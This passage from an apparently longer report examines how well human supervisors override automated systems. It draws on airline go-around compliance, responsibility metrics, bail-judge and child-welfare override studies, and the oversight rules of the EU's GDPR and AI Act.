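Airlines expect an aircraft to be *stable* by a set height on the approach, often 1,000 feet, or 500 feet in good visibility. Stable means on the correct path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with the wheels and flaps set for landing. If the aircraft is not stable by then, or becomes unstable later, the crew should go around. They can still go around until they deploy the thrust reversers on the runway.

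A go-around poses a similar problem to overriding a machine, even on the many approaches that pilots fly by hand, because the crew has to abandon a course of action that will probably turn out fine. Go-arounds are also unusually easy to study because aircraft record their speed, height and position, so an airline can count the times when a crew should have gone around and did not.

In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, written for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) set out to explain why crews so rarely follow the rule. They estimate that about 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of those. If 4,000 of 100,000 approaches are unstable, crews go around in about 120 and continue towards a landing in the other 3,880.

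It is less clear how many accidents full compliance would prevent. Blajev and Curtis suggest about half. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of those that a go-around could have prevented (83%). But the 83% comes from a study of *runway excursions*, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. Excursions made up only 33% of accidents, so applying the figure to them alone gives about 27%. Blajev and Curtis also cite an analysis that found a similar share for all approach and landing accidents, but they concede that such studies are somewhat subjective.

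Going around also has risks. Blajev and Curtis report that one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running low on fuel. The share among all go-arounds may be lower, because crews are probably more likely to report the eventful ones. In flight data from more than 1,500 go-arounds, crews exceeded the speed limit for extended flaps in 2.4% of go-arounds in single-aisle jets and 3.4% in larger jets. These figures cover only one kind of error, so they do not give an overall rate either.

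Pilots get little practice at go-arounds, which adds to the risk. A short-haul pilot goes around once or twice a year on average, and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. Hesitating may also increase the risk. In a review of 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports, the crew had delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases but only 8% of the moderate-risk ones.

### Little penalty and few go-arounds

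The study included an online survey of 2,340 pilots. Each described either their last go-around or the last time they had continued an unstable approach. About half the pilots had recently done both, and the researchers chose at random which one these pilots described. The random choice makes the comparison fairer by mixing cautious and bold pilots in both groups.

| Pilots who had done both | Describing a go-around | Describing a continued approach |
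|---|---|---|
| Judged the approach risky or unmanageable (1 to 6)* | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Felt confident about flying a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Felt peer or professional pressure to land (1 to 4)* | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for continuing | 50% | 45% |
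| Thought afterwards that they should have decided differently (1 to 6)* | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Pilots seem to have believed the promise not to punish go-arounds, since very few expected a reprimand and most expected support. Yet crews continued nearly all their unstable approaches, so removing the penalty for overriding was not enough to make go-arounds common.

A lack of punishment also doesn't fully explain why pilots continued. Blajev and Curtis write that pilots have no real disincentive to continue, but nearly half of the pilots said their company reprimands pilots for it. Pilots describing a continued approach were about as likely to say this as those describing a go-around. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, Curtis explained that "no disincentive" meant pilots would get no feedback either way if they ignored the policy. A company may well have a rule about reprimands but seldom apply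 it.

The two groups differed most in how risky the approach seemed when they made the decision. Part of that difference was real, since the pilots who went around were more likely to report wind shear, a contaminated runway or poor visibility. Hindsight probably added to it, because an approach that ended in a safe landing is easy to remember as manageable.

Experience also leads pilots to believe that continuing an unstable approach is safe. *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a notice from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, states that an adverse event is 80 to 100 times more likely when a crew continues an unstable approach. Most of these events are hard landings, deep landings (touching down too far along the runway) and tail strikes. If one stable approach in 100,000 ended in such an event, about one continued unstable approach in 1,000 would, and crews would see the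 other 999 end normally. A no-fault policy reduces the penalty for an unnecessary go-around, but a pilot who has never seen a continued unstable approach cause harm still has little reason to go around on weaker evidence.

Colleagues made a difference too. Among pilots who described a go-around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who continued. People are more likely to speak up on a bad approach, so the prompts may not have caused the whole difference. But pilots who continued also reported more discomfort about challenging others and being challenged. For them, backing from the other pilot may have mattered more than backing from management.

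### Managers who did not know

Blajev and Curtis also surveyed managers responsible for go-around policy or for the daily quality of flight operations. Of 880 people who visited the survey page, 164 completed it, and 128 had suitable jobs. Those who took part were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not.

Even so, only 32% of managers claimed to know how often crews in the industry follow the policy. The managers who gave an estimate put compliance at 20% on average, when the true figure was about 3%. Their estimates for their own airlines averaged 34%. Some may have worked for airlines with unusually high compliance, but it is unlikely that most did. Nearly all their companies had a programme for analysing flight data, yet fewer than half the managers at those companies gave a compliance rate from it.

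Many of these programmes raised an alert only when an approach broke more than one of the stability criteria, although the written policy usually required a go-around after one. Managers had in effect chosen not to hear about some of the approaches that pilots were required to abandon. A pilot could reasonably conclude that the airline did not mean the rule literally.

Of the managers surveyed, 37% disagreed that they personally debriefed every crew that broke the policy, though some of them may have left the task to a colleague. The managers who saw the most risk in their airline's record tended to have less power to change the policy.

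### Compliance since the study

The best later figures come from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint US government-industry group. CAST's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022) examined US flights from 2015 to 2018. Crews went around after 3% of unstable approaches and 16% of "egregious" ones, the most severe category. CAST's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) gives under 5% and 18%, and mentions a recent upward trend in the egregious cases. The latter figures may predate 2024, because CAST adopted the plan in December 2022 and its later revisions changed only deadlines.

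The CAA warned in August 2026 that the number of unstable approaches continued to landing had risen. It did not publish a compliance rate, so more flights or better reporting could explain part of the increase. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), an opinion column on the warning, puts compliance at 3% to 5%, but this is a historical US range, not a new measurement. Crews may have become slightly better at abandoning the worst approaches, but there is no good evidence that they now abandon most unstable ones.

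Compliance can be high, though. Blajev and Curtis heard off the record that a couple of airlines were close to 100%. CAST also found large differences between airlines and called for research into whether training, culture or something else explained them.

### Changing the rule or following up the misses

One proposed remedy is to make the criteria more realistic. Pilots in the 2017 survey thought an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but they could still correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500. Blajev and Curtis proposed criteria closer to this view. According to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, ICAO's slides on the study, the aircraft should be ready for landing at 1,000 feet and stable at 500, but the crew must go around only if it is still unstable at 300.

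Pilots may take such a rule more seriously, and it would avoid some go-arounds that are riskier than landing. But it also leaves pilots less time to act. At a descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft is about 86 seconds from the ground at 1,000 feet and about 26 seconds at 300 feet. The CAA warns that a lower limit for visual approaches may encourage rushed approaches and put more time pressure on the go-around. A looser rule would also raise the compliance rate even if no pilot behaved differently, so an airline could not judge the change by that rate alone.

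The CAA instead expects captains to justify a decision to continue the landing. The captain keeps the final say, but should continue only if a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft, makes going around riskier. Busy airspace, the schedule and unease about flying the manoeuvre are not normally good enough reasons. The CAA also wants crews to practise go-arounds from awkward heights and speeds, not only from the usual, well-prepared point.

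Blajev and Curtis think that automatic alerts could be the most effective remedy. An alert does not depend on a junior pilot contradicting a captain, and it can repeat until the crew corrects the problem. Their claim is plausible, but their study did not test it. Crews would also learn to ignore an alert that sounds during many harmless deviations, so the criteria still have to be good.

Compliance targets are meant to get managers' attention. An airline first has to find out its own compliance rate, which many managers in the survey did not know. Managers could then meet the target by changing what counts as unstable, for example by ignoring approaches that break only one criterion. From 2013 to 2015, one airline combined targets with an investigation of every unstable approach that its crews continued. The slides describe this programme but give no results.

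That kind of investigation could also work without a target. Blajev and Curtis recommend following up every continued approach without punishing the crew. This gives pilots the feedback they said they lacked and can uncover causes that a reprimand would not fix, such as late instructions from air traffic control. The CAA similarly asks airlines to combine flight data with crews' own accounts. AIN takes a harder line, attributing continued approaches to deliberate non-compliance, poor teamwork or a failure of leadership by the captain. These surely explain some cases, but a crew that expects to be blamed has good reason to say little, and the flight recorder shows only what the aircraft did, not why the crew continued.

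No trial has compared these remedies. Follow-up looks like the best place to start because it helps an airline choose among the others. If crews keep saying the rule is unrealistic, the airline can review the criteria, and if they did not notice the deviation, an alert makes more sense.

Most employers have nothing like a flight recorder to count misses, so they would have to look for them. The accounts clerk who was docked for false alarms let 145 errors through in 10,000 payments. If the company checked a random 500 of the payments the clerk had accepted, it would find about seven of those errors. It could then ask why the clerk had accepted each one. The clerk might not have seen the invoice, might have run out of time, or might have spotted the error but assumed the finance director would reinstate the payment anyway.

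## Measuring how much the supervisor decides

Asking why each error got through also lets the company estimate how often each link of the intervention chain works. Suppose it traces 100 wrong payments. The clerk noticed 80 of them, diagnosed 60, decided to cancel 54 and did cancel all 54, but the bank received only 27 of the cancellations in time. The five links worked 80%, 75%, 90%, 100% and 50% of the time, and

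P(override works) = P(notice) × P(diagnose) × P(decide) × P(act) × P(take effect),

which comes to 27%. Each probability after the first is *conditional*, meaning that it covers only the cases that got through the earlier links.

As noted earlier, a chain of five links that each work 90% of the time works about 59% of the time. If one of those links works only 10% of the time, the chain works 6.6% of the time. Making the other four perfect would raise that to 10%, the most the chain can reach unless the weak link improves. Improving the weak link from 10% to 20%, with the others still at 90%, would raise it to 13%.

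Multiplying each link's average instead of its conditional chance gives the wrong answer when the links tend to fail together. Suppose each of five links works 100% of the time on quiet days and 80% on busy ones, and half the days are busy. The whole chain works 66% of the time, because the failures cluster on the busy days. Each link averages 90%, so multiplying the averages would give only 59%.

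The formula counts only the errors that the clerk stops, so the company has to count false alarms as well.

Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another if both help with the same link. An alarm can direct a busy clerk to the right payment, and a screen that puts the invoice beside the payment can help a clerk who has forgotten what a normal invoice looks like. The clerk can also use time saved at one link on the next. Even a penalty for false alarms does less damage when the evidence is clear, as in the earlier figures for the penalised clerk.

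Nothing earlier in the chain can make up for an override that has no effect. If the finance director reinstates every cancelled payment, a faster or more skilful clerk only produces more cancellations for the director to undo. Extra time helps an unskilled clerk only if the clerk can do something useful with it, such as phone the supplier. The crew of Lion Air 610, for example, had several minutes but never identified the fault.

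### The person's share of the decision

A supervisor may complete every link and still contribute little, because the machine is usually right and the sensible choice is to agree with it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure a person's actual contribution to what happens, which they call *causal responsibility*. They distinguish it from *role responsibility*, the duties for which a person is accountable.

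It uses *entropy*, written *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *X* the action chosen by a person who has the final say. Then

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains about the person's action once the machine's recommendation is known, and *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the two together. The score is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated.

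Suppose a factory inspector decides whether to reject items, 40% of which are defective. A machine recommends rejecting or accepting each one, and the inspector can overrule it. Working alone, the machine is right about 87.5% of the time (a *d'* of 2.3) and the inspector about 69% (a *d'* of 1). Accepting a defective item costs somewhat more than rejecting a good one. An inspector who combined both sources of information as well as possible would act like this:

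| Per 1,000 items | Machine says reject | Machine says accept |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector agrees | 417 | 567 |
| Inspector overrules | 8 | 8 |

The inspector's actions have an entropy of about 0.98 bits, of which 0.12 remain once the machine's recommendations are known. The inspector's responsibility is therefore about 12%, even though the inspector has the final say on every item. Slightly more of the 16 overrides are right than wrong, so accuracy rises only from 87.5% to 87.8%.

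The 12% is a share of uncertainty rather than of decisions, of which the inspector changes only 1.6%. A higher score doesn't mean better decisions either, since a supervisor who tossed a coin would score 1. A supervisor who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because the machine's output would still predict each action perfectly.

In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the person's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, provided both weigh errors the same way.

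### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

The inspector's task comes from an experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, in which Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students judge whether rectangles came from a longer, "defective" group or a shorter, "intact" one. The researchers controlled how well each student could do alone by setting how much the two groups overlapped. Every student worked with both a weak and an accurate system. In a second experiment, 30 students with a *d'* of 1 worked with two accurate systems, one of which had such a low threshold that it flagged 65% of the intact items.

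The calculated score assumes ideal choices, while the measured score comes from the choices students made. Students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student and system | Calculated | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate student, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate student, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
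| Second experiment: weak student, accurate system | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: same, but system flags far more | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The calculation was close in most conditions but far too low for weak students with an accurate system. These students trusted themselves too much and had more influence than was optimal under the model, which made the results worse. In the first experiment, they and the system together reached a *d'* of only 2.0, while the system alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

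The system that flagged too much left more of the decision to the students, even though it was much better than they were at telling the items apart. Only about half of its warnings were right, so the students had to judge the flagged items themselves. A supervisor who weighs errors differently from the machine's designers may therefore have a large share of the decision despite knowing less.

Felt responsibility rose and fell with measured responsibility (correlation 0.94), but this correlation was calculated from six group averages, so it does not show that each person judged their own share accurately. The students' ratings depended most on how good they thought the system was.

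The calculated score assumes that the person is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and has information independent of the machine's. The measured score needs only a record of recommendations and actions, but both scores assume that behaviour stays stable over time. A score for a whole year would mix a supervisor's first month with their last, so Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating it at intervals. The model also ignores time, so a person who must approve each action can get the same score as one who may only veto it, although a veto may come too late.

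Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the operator starts a wash. If the sensor is wrong, detergent ruins the milk. The sensor's alerts are right 99.975% of the time, and operators thought they could judge a tank's state correctly 90% of the time. Even when the operator believes that a tank still holds milk, the alert is 99.8% likely to be right. Checking an empty tank costs 750 shekels in lost production, and washing a full one costs 5,040 on average. With wrong alerts this rare, always obeying the alert costs least, so the operator's calculated responsibility is zero.

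The researchers asked five employees how responsible an operator was for ruining 2,000 litres of milk by obeying a false alert. A control-room operator assigned the operator little responsibility, but the other four, including the chief financial officer, assigned the operator most or all of it. The researchers acknowledge that five interviews are only anecdotal evidence. The shift supervisor reasonably said that the operator could have called for advice. On the factory's figures, when the operator doubts an alert, any check that costs less than about 11 shekels is worthwhile, and a phone call might cost less than that. The score of zero therefore depends on which options the calculation includes.

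### Testing supervisors at work

The Dagstuhl framework, which Gaube and colleagues developed from a 2025 seminar, measures oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three levels of effectiveness, each of which needs a different test. In *handover*, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, they find and override bad outputs. In *synergy*, they also leave good outputs alone, and person and machine together do better than either would separately.

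A drill is a suitable way to test handover. The company stages a fault without warning and records when the supervisor completes each step. The drill should continue until the override takes effect, because a clerk may press "cancel" in time and the bank may still not act on it. Drills can become routine, as the Patriot crews' drills did.

To measure how well the clerk detects errors, the company can plant incorrect payments in the clerk's queue, as researchers have planted errors among the commands of AI agents. It then counts how many planted payments the clerk stops and how many correct ones the clerk stops by mistake. Someone must be able to stop any planted payment that the clerk misses.

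A few planted errors can't give a precise estimate of how often a clerk catches mistakes. A clerk who catches nine out of ten may have a true catch rate from about 55% to nearly 100% (a 95% confidence interval). Catching 90 out of 100 narrows the range to roughly 82% to 95%. But planting errors too often makes them easier to catch, because people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. At one planted error per hundred payments, a clerk who checks 54 payments an hour would need about five working weeks to see 100 of them. The test also covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

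The company can use the framework's preconditions for monitoring and intervention to help explain a miss. It can check whether the relevant information was available, whether the clerk noticed it and interpreted it correctly, and whether the clerk was able to act and had a workable way to do so. Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who monitors what, how often, and when they should intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. The template has no pass mark, and Gaube and colleagues list the evaluation of oversight among the field's open problems.

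Many organisations already record how often people override a machine, but the rate means little by itself. Each of these clerks overrides 1% of 10,000 payments:

| | Wrong payments | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Clerk B | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Clerk C | 100 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

Checking whether the overrides were right would expose Clerk C but not Clerk B, whose overrides were all correct. To find the errors B missed, the company also has to check a sample of the payments B accepted.

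Measuring synergy requires comparing the machine alone, the person alone and the two together, so the person has to judge some cases without seeing the machine's output. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in court decisions, describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. A company that compared only the two groups of people would conclude that the combination worked well and not notice that the people were making the algorithm's results worse.

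Comparing decisions made with and without the machine's advice also shows how much the advice influences people. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The algorithm's predictions had not changed, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, so the judges were responding to the recommendation itself. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. A judge may, for instance, find it easier to defend a release that the algorithm recommended.

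### When overrides make decisions worse

Giving people more power to override could be a mistake if they use it badly. Some of the best evidence for this worry comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and judges could override it for any reason. They did so in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

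A judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests), whether or not the judge picks the right people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 83% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so the researchers relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, and the researchers extrapolated from those judges' results to everyone below that score.

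Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. Good and bad judges overrode at similar rates, so a court could not have told them apart by counting overrides.

The more accurate and less accurate judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to weak signs, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the aggravating factors in the pretrial report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

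These judges had the power to change outcomes, and most used it badly. Real authority is the ability to change outcomes, which does not guarantee good decisions. The measures differ in whether they capture that ability or the quality of the decisions.

| Measure | Having authority | Using it well |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | Yes, for the fault it stages | Partly |
| Responsibility score | Partly: a low score may mean a powerless supervisor or one who sensibly defers | No |
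| Override rate | Partly: overrides that take effect show some power | No |
| Planted errors among correct cases | Yes, if the supervisor catches them | Yes |
| Machine alone, person alone, both together | No | Yes |

People can also use their authority well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a technical fault that worked like a planted-error test at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The fault fed the scoring tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real values, so some scores were too high or too low. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

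The workers could consult the caller's account and the county's records, so they had evidence unaffected by the fault. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly off. The study shows that people can catch errors under good conditions, but it does not establish that their decisions were better for the children overall. Workers who departed from a correct score were not always mistaken, because the score measured only one of the things they had to consider.

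The results of overriding an algorithm depend on the place and the direction of the override. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research from Kentucky, where judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges spared young people some of the longer sentences that following a risk tool would have produced. Assamidanov and Powell found in *Striking a Balance* (2023) that parolees reoffended less when officers moved them to closer supervision than an algorithm recommended. The officers may have judged well whom to watch, or closer supervision may help most parolees.

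The machine can also be the wrong standard. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a pretrial risk score, and its results suggest the algorithm's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. A judge who released more people for that reason might be improving on the algorithm, but the comparison by Angelova and colleagues holds the release rate fixed, so it would rate the judge as no better.

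Average accuracy is only one reason to keep an override. As other reasons, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions errors in the data, unusual cases, and the view that human decisions are more legitimate. A court could accept slightly worse routine decisions to guard against rare, serious errors, but it would need evidence that its judges catch those errors.

Angelova and colleagues suggest helping weaker judges learn from the best and, where that fails, limiting the weaker judges' discretion. But even with about 610 cases per judge on average, the study's estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how well any individual judge performed. A court would therefore need a better way to identify its best judges before it could reserve the override for them.

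## What the law requires of human intervention

Two European Union laws deal most directly with the right to override a machine. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people when a machine makes decisions about them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems in areas such as hiring, lending and policing. Neither would help the accounts clerk much, because a payment to a company is not a decision about an individual and the AI Act does not list supplier payments among its high-risk uses. Both would apply to a loan officer who reviews refusals by a credit-scoring program.

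### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

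A human can therefore intervene during the decision or after it. If someone takes a real part in the decision, it falls outside Article 22. If nobody does, Article 22 may entitle the person affected to a human review afterwards. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, calls these first-degree and second-degree oversight. A second-degree reviewer can only correct a decision the machine has already made, so an applicant refused a mortgage may lose the house before the refusal is corrected.

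Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an easy way around it is to add a person who approves everything. The EU's data protection regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, addressed this in guidance in 2017. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person doing it must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. This comes close to a test of real authority, but it doesn't cover how long the person has to review each decision or what happens to someone who changes too many.

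### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

In 2023, courts had to decide how much a human must contribute to a decision. One case, before the EU Court of Justice, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

The Court held in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as a decision. SCHUFA could then refuse to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender usually could not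 explain it.

Under the judgment, it matters who shapes the outcome as well as who signs the decision. But the Court did not define "strongly", and a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that people are deferring to the machine. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). (The Supervisor, or EDPS, oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.) The officers may have stopped thinking, or the program may usually have been right. In Douer and Meyer's calculation, an inspector who made the best possible use of the evidence would agree with the machine 98% of the time.

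In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that specialist staff had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the review was more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualified its staff to judge the cases, and the staff had not spoken to the drivers. The court also ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions.

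Requiring the company to prove that its review was real makes sense because the company holds the records. But courts hear only the cases that people bring, so a company can keep conducting symbolic reviews for years.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier, which AK Europa opposed. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the Article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

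### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules also cover systems that only make recommendations, provided they count as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly about the *provider*, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
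- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Otherwise, the deployer is free to organise its own staff and resources.

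For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. According to the Act's preamble, this is because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. Laux suggests that a second person may also guard against bad incentives.

Laux, writing while the Act was still a draft, complained that it required effective oversight without specifying how to achieve it. If a stop button were enough, the Act would require very little. The adopted text leaves much of this problem unsolved, but it omits a Parliament proposal that people not interfere if doing so would increase risks or harm the system's performance. The omission probably helps supervisors, who can seldom be sure beforehand that an override will not make things worse.

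### When the rules apply

Neither Article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them. This amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
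|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the model's design changes significantly.

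The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards on human oversight that the Commission requested are still in development.

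The amendments did not rewrite Articles 14 and 26, but the Commission may now limit Article 14 for certain products if other EU safety law gives equal or better protection. The amendments also weakened the separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers of all AI systems used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose competent supervisors.

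### The six conditions in the legal texts

The two laws deal best with what the supervisor can see and is allowed to do.

| Condition | GDPR Article 22 and the 2017 guidance | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Implied: the reviewer must consider all relevant data | Implied by "effectively overseen" |
| Sight of the system's state | Partly required: access to relevant data | Required |
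| Retained skill | Competence required, practice omitted | Competence and training required, practice omitted |
| Spare attention | Omitted | Awareness of automation bias required, workload omitted |
| Organisational backing | Authority required | Authority and support required |
| Freedom from penalties for false alarms | Omitted, though authority may imply it | Omitted, though authority and support may imply it |

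**Time.** Suppose a bank gives one loan officer 400 refusals to review in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the officer can properly review only 48. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the other 352 applicants did not get a meaningful review. But the guidance sets no minimum time, and the AI Act does not require a provider to state how much time its system leaves for an override. The EDPS recommends allowing enough time for the particular decision, since confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driver broke the law.

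**Workload.** Telling an overloaded loan officer to remain aware of automation bias does not reduce the officer's workload. The Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have required supervisors to have "the necessary resources", but the adopted Article 26 requires "support". A court might decide that support includes enough colleagues to share the work, but a deployer could respond that it is free to organise its own resources.

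Lawmakers can be more specific when they regulate one task, as with the limits on cervical slides in US laboratories and on X-ray screening at EU airports. A single limit for every high-risk AI system would make little sense, but the Act could have required each deployer to set and justify its own.

A supervisor can have the authority to override and still be penalized for using it. The EDPS describes a Polish employment service that used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups with different levels of help. Advisers could formally change the classification, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A ban would presumably breach a duty to give supervisors authority. The AI Act's wording less clearly covers a poor performance review given for too many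 overrides.

The US offshore stop-work rule explicitly protects workers from reprisal. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers companies such as Uber, requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively. It also protects those staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so there is little evidence yet of whether it works.

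Even when employees are protected from punishment for overriding a machine, ordinary targets can still discourage careful review, because it puts them behind schedule. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS discusses, staff were supposed to review automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits. Many let the notices through without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

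### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that better wording would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued as follows:

1. People are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly.
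2. The policies nevertheless give the impression that somebody will catch the errors.
3. Agencies can therefore adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and can point to the human when something goes wrong.

Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the decision needs one and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. If no evidence exists, the agency would have to run experiments with people using the algorithm. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

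The bail judges mostly did worse than their algorithm, which supports Green's first step. But the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores, and this is evidence against that step as a universal claim. Green's proposal, however, depends only on the weaker claim that oversight often fails and that agencies seldom check. The proposal is weakest at the approval stage, because a public body can also approve a bad system, and its approval may make the system look even more legitimate.

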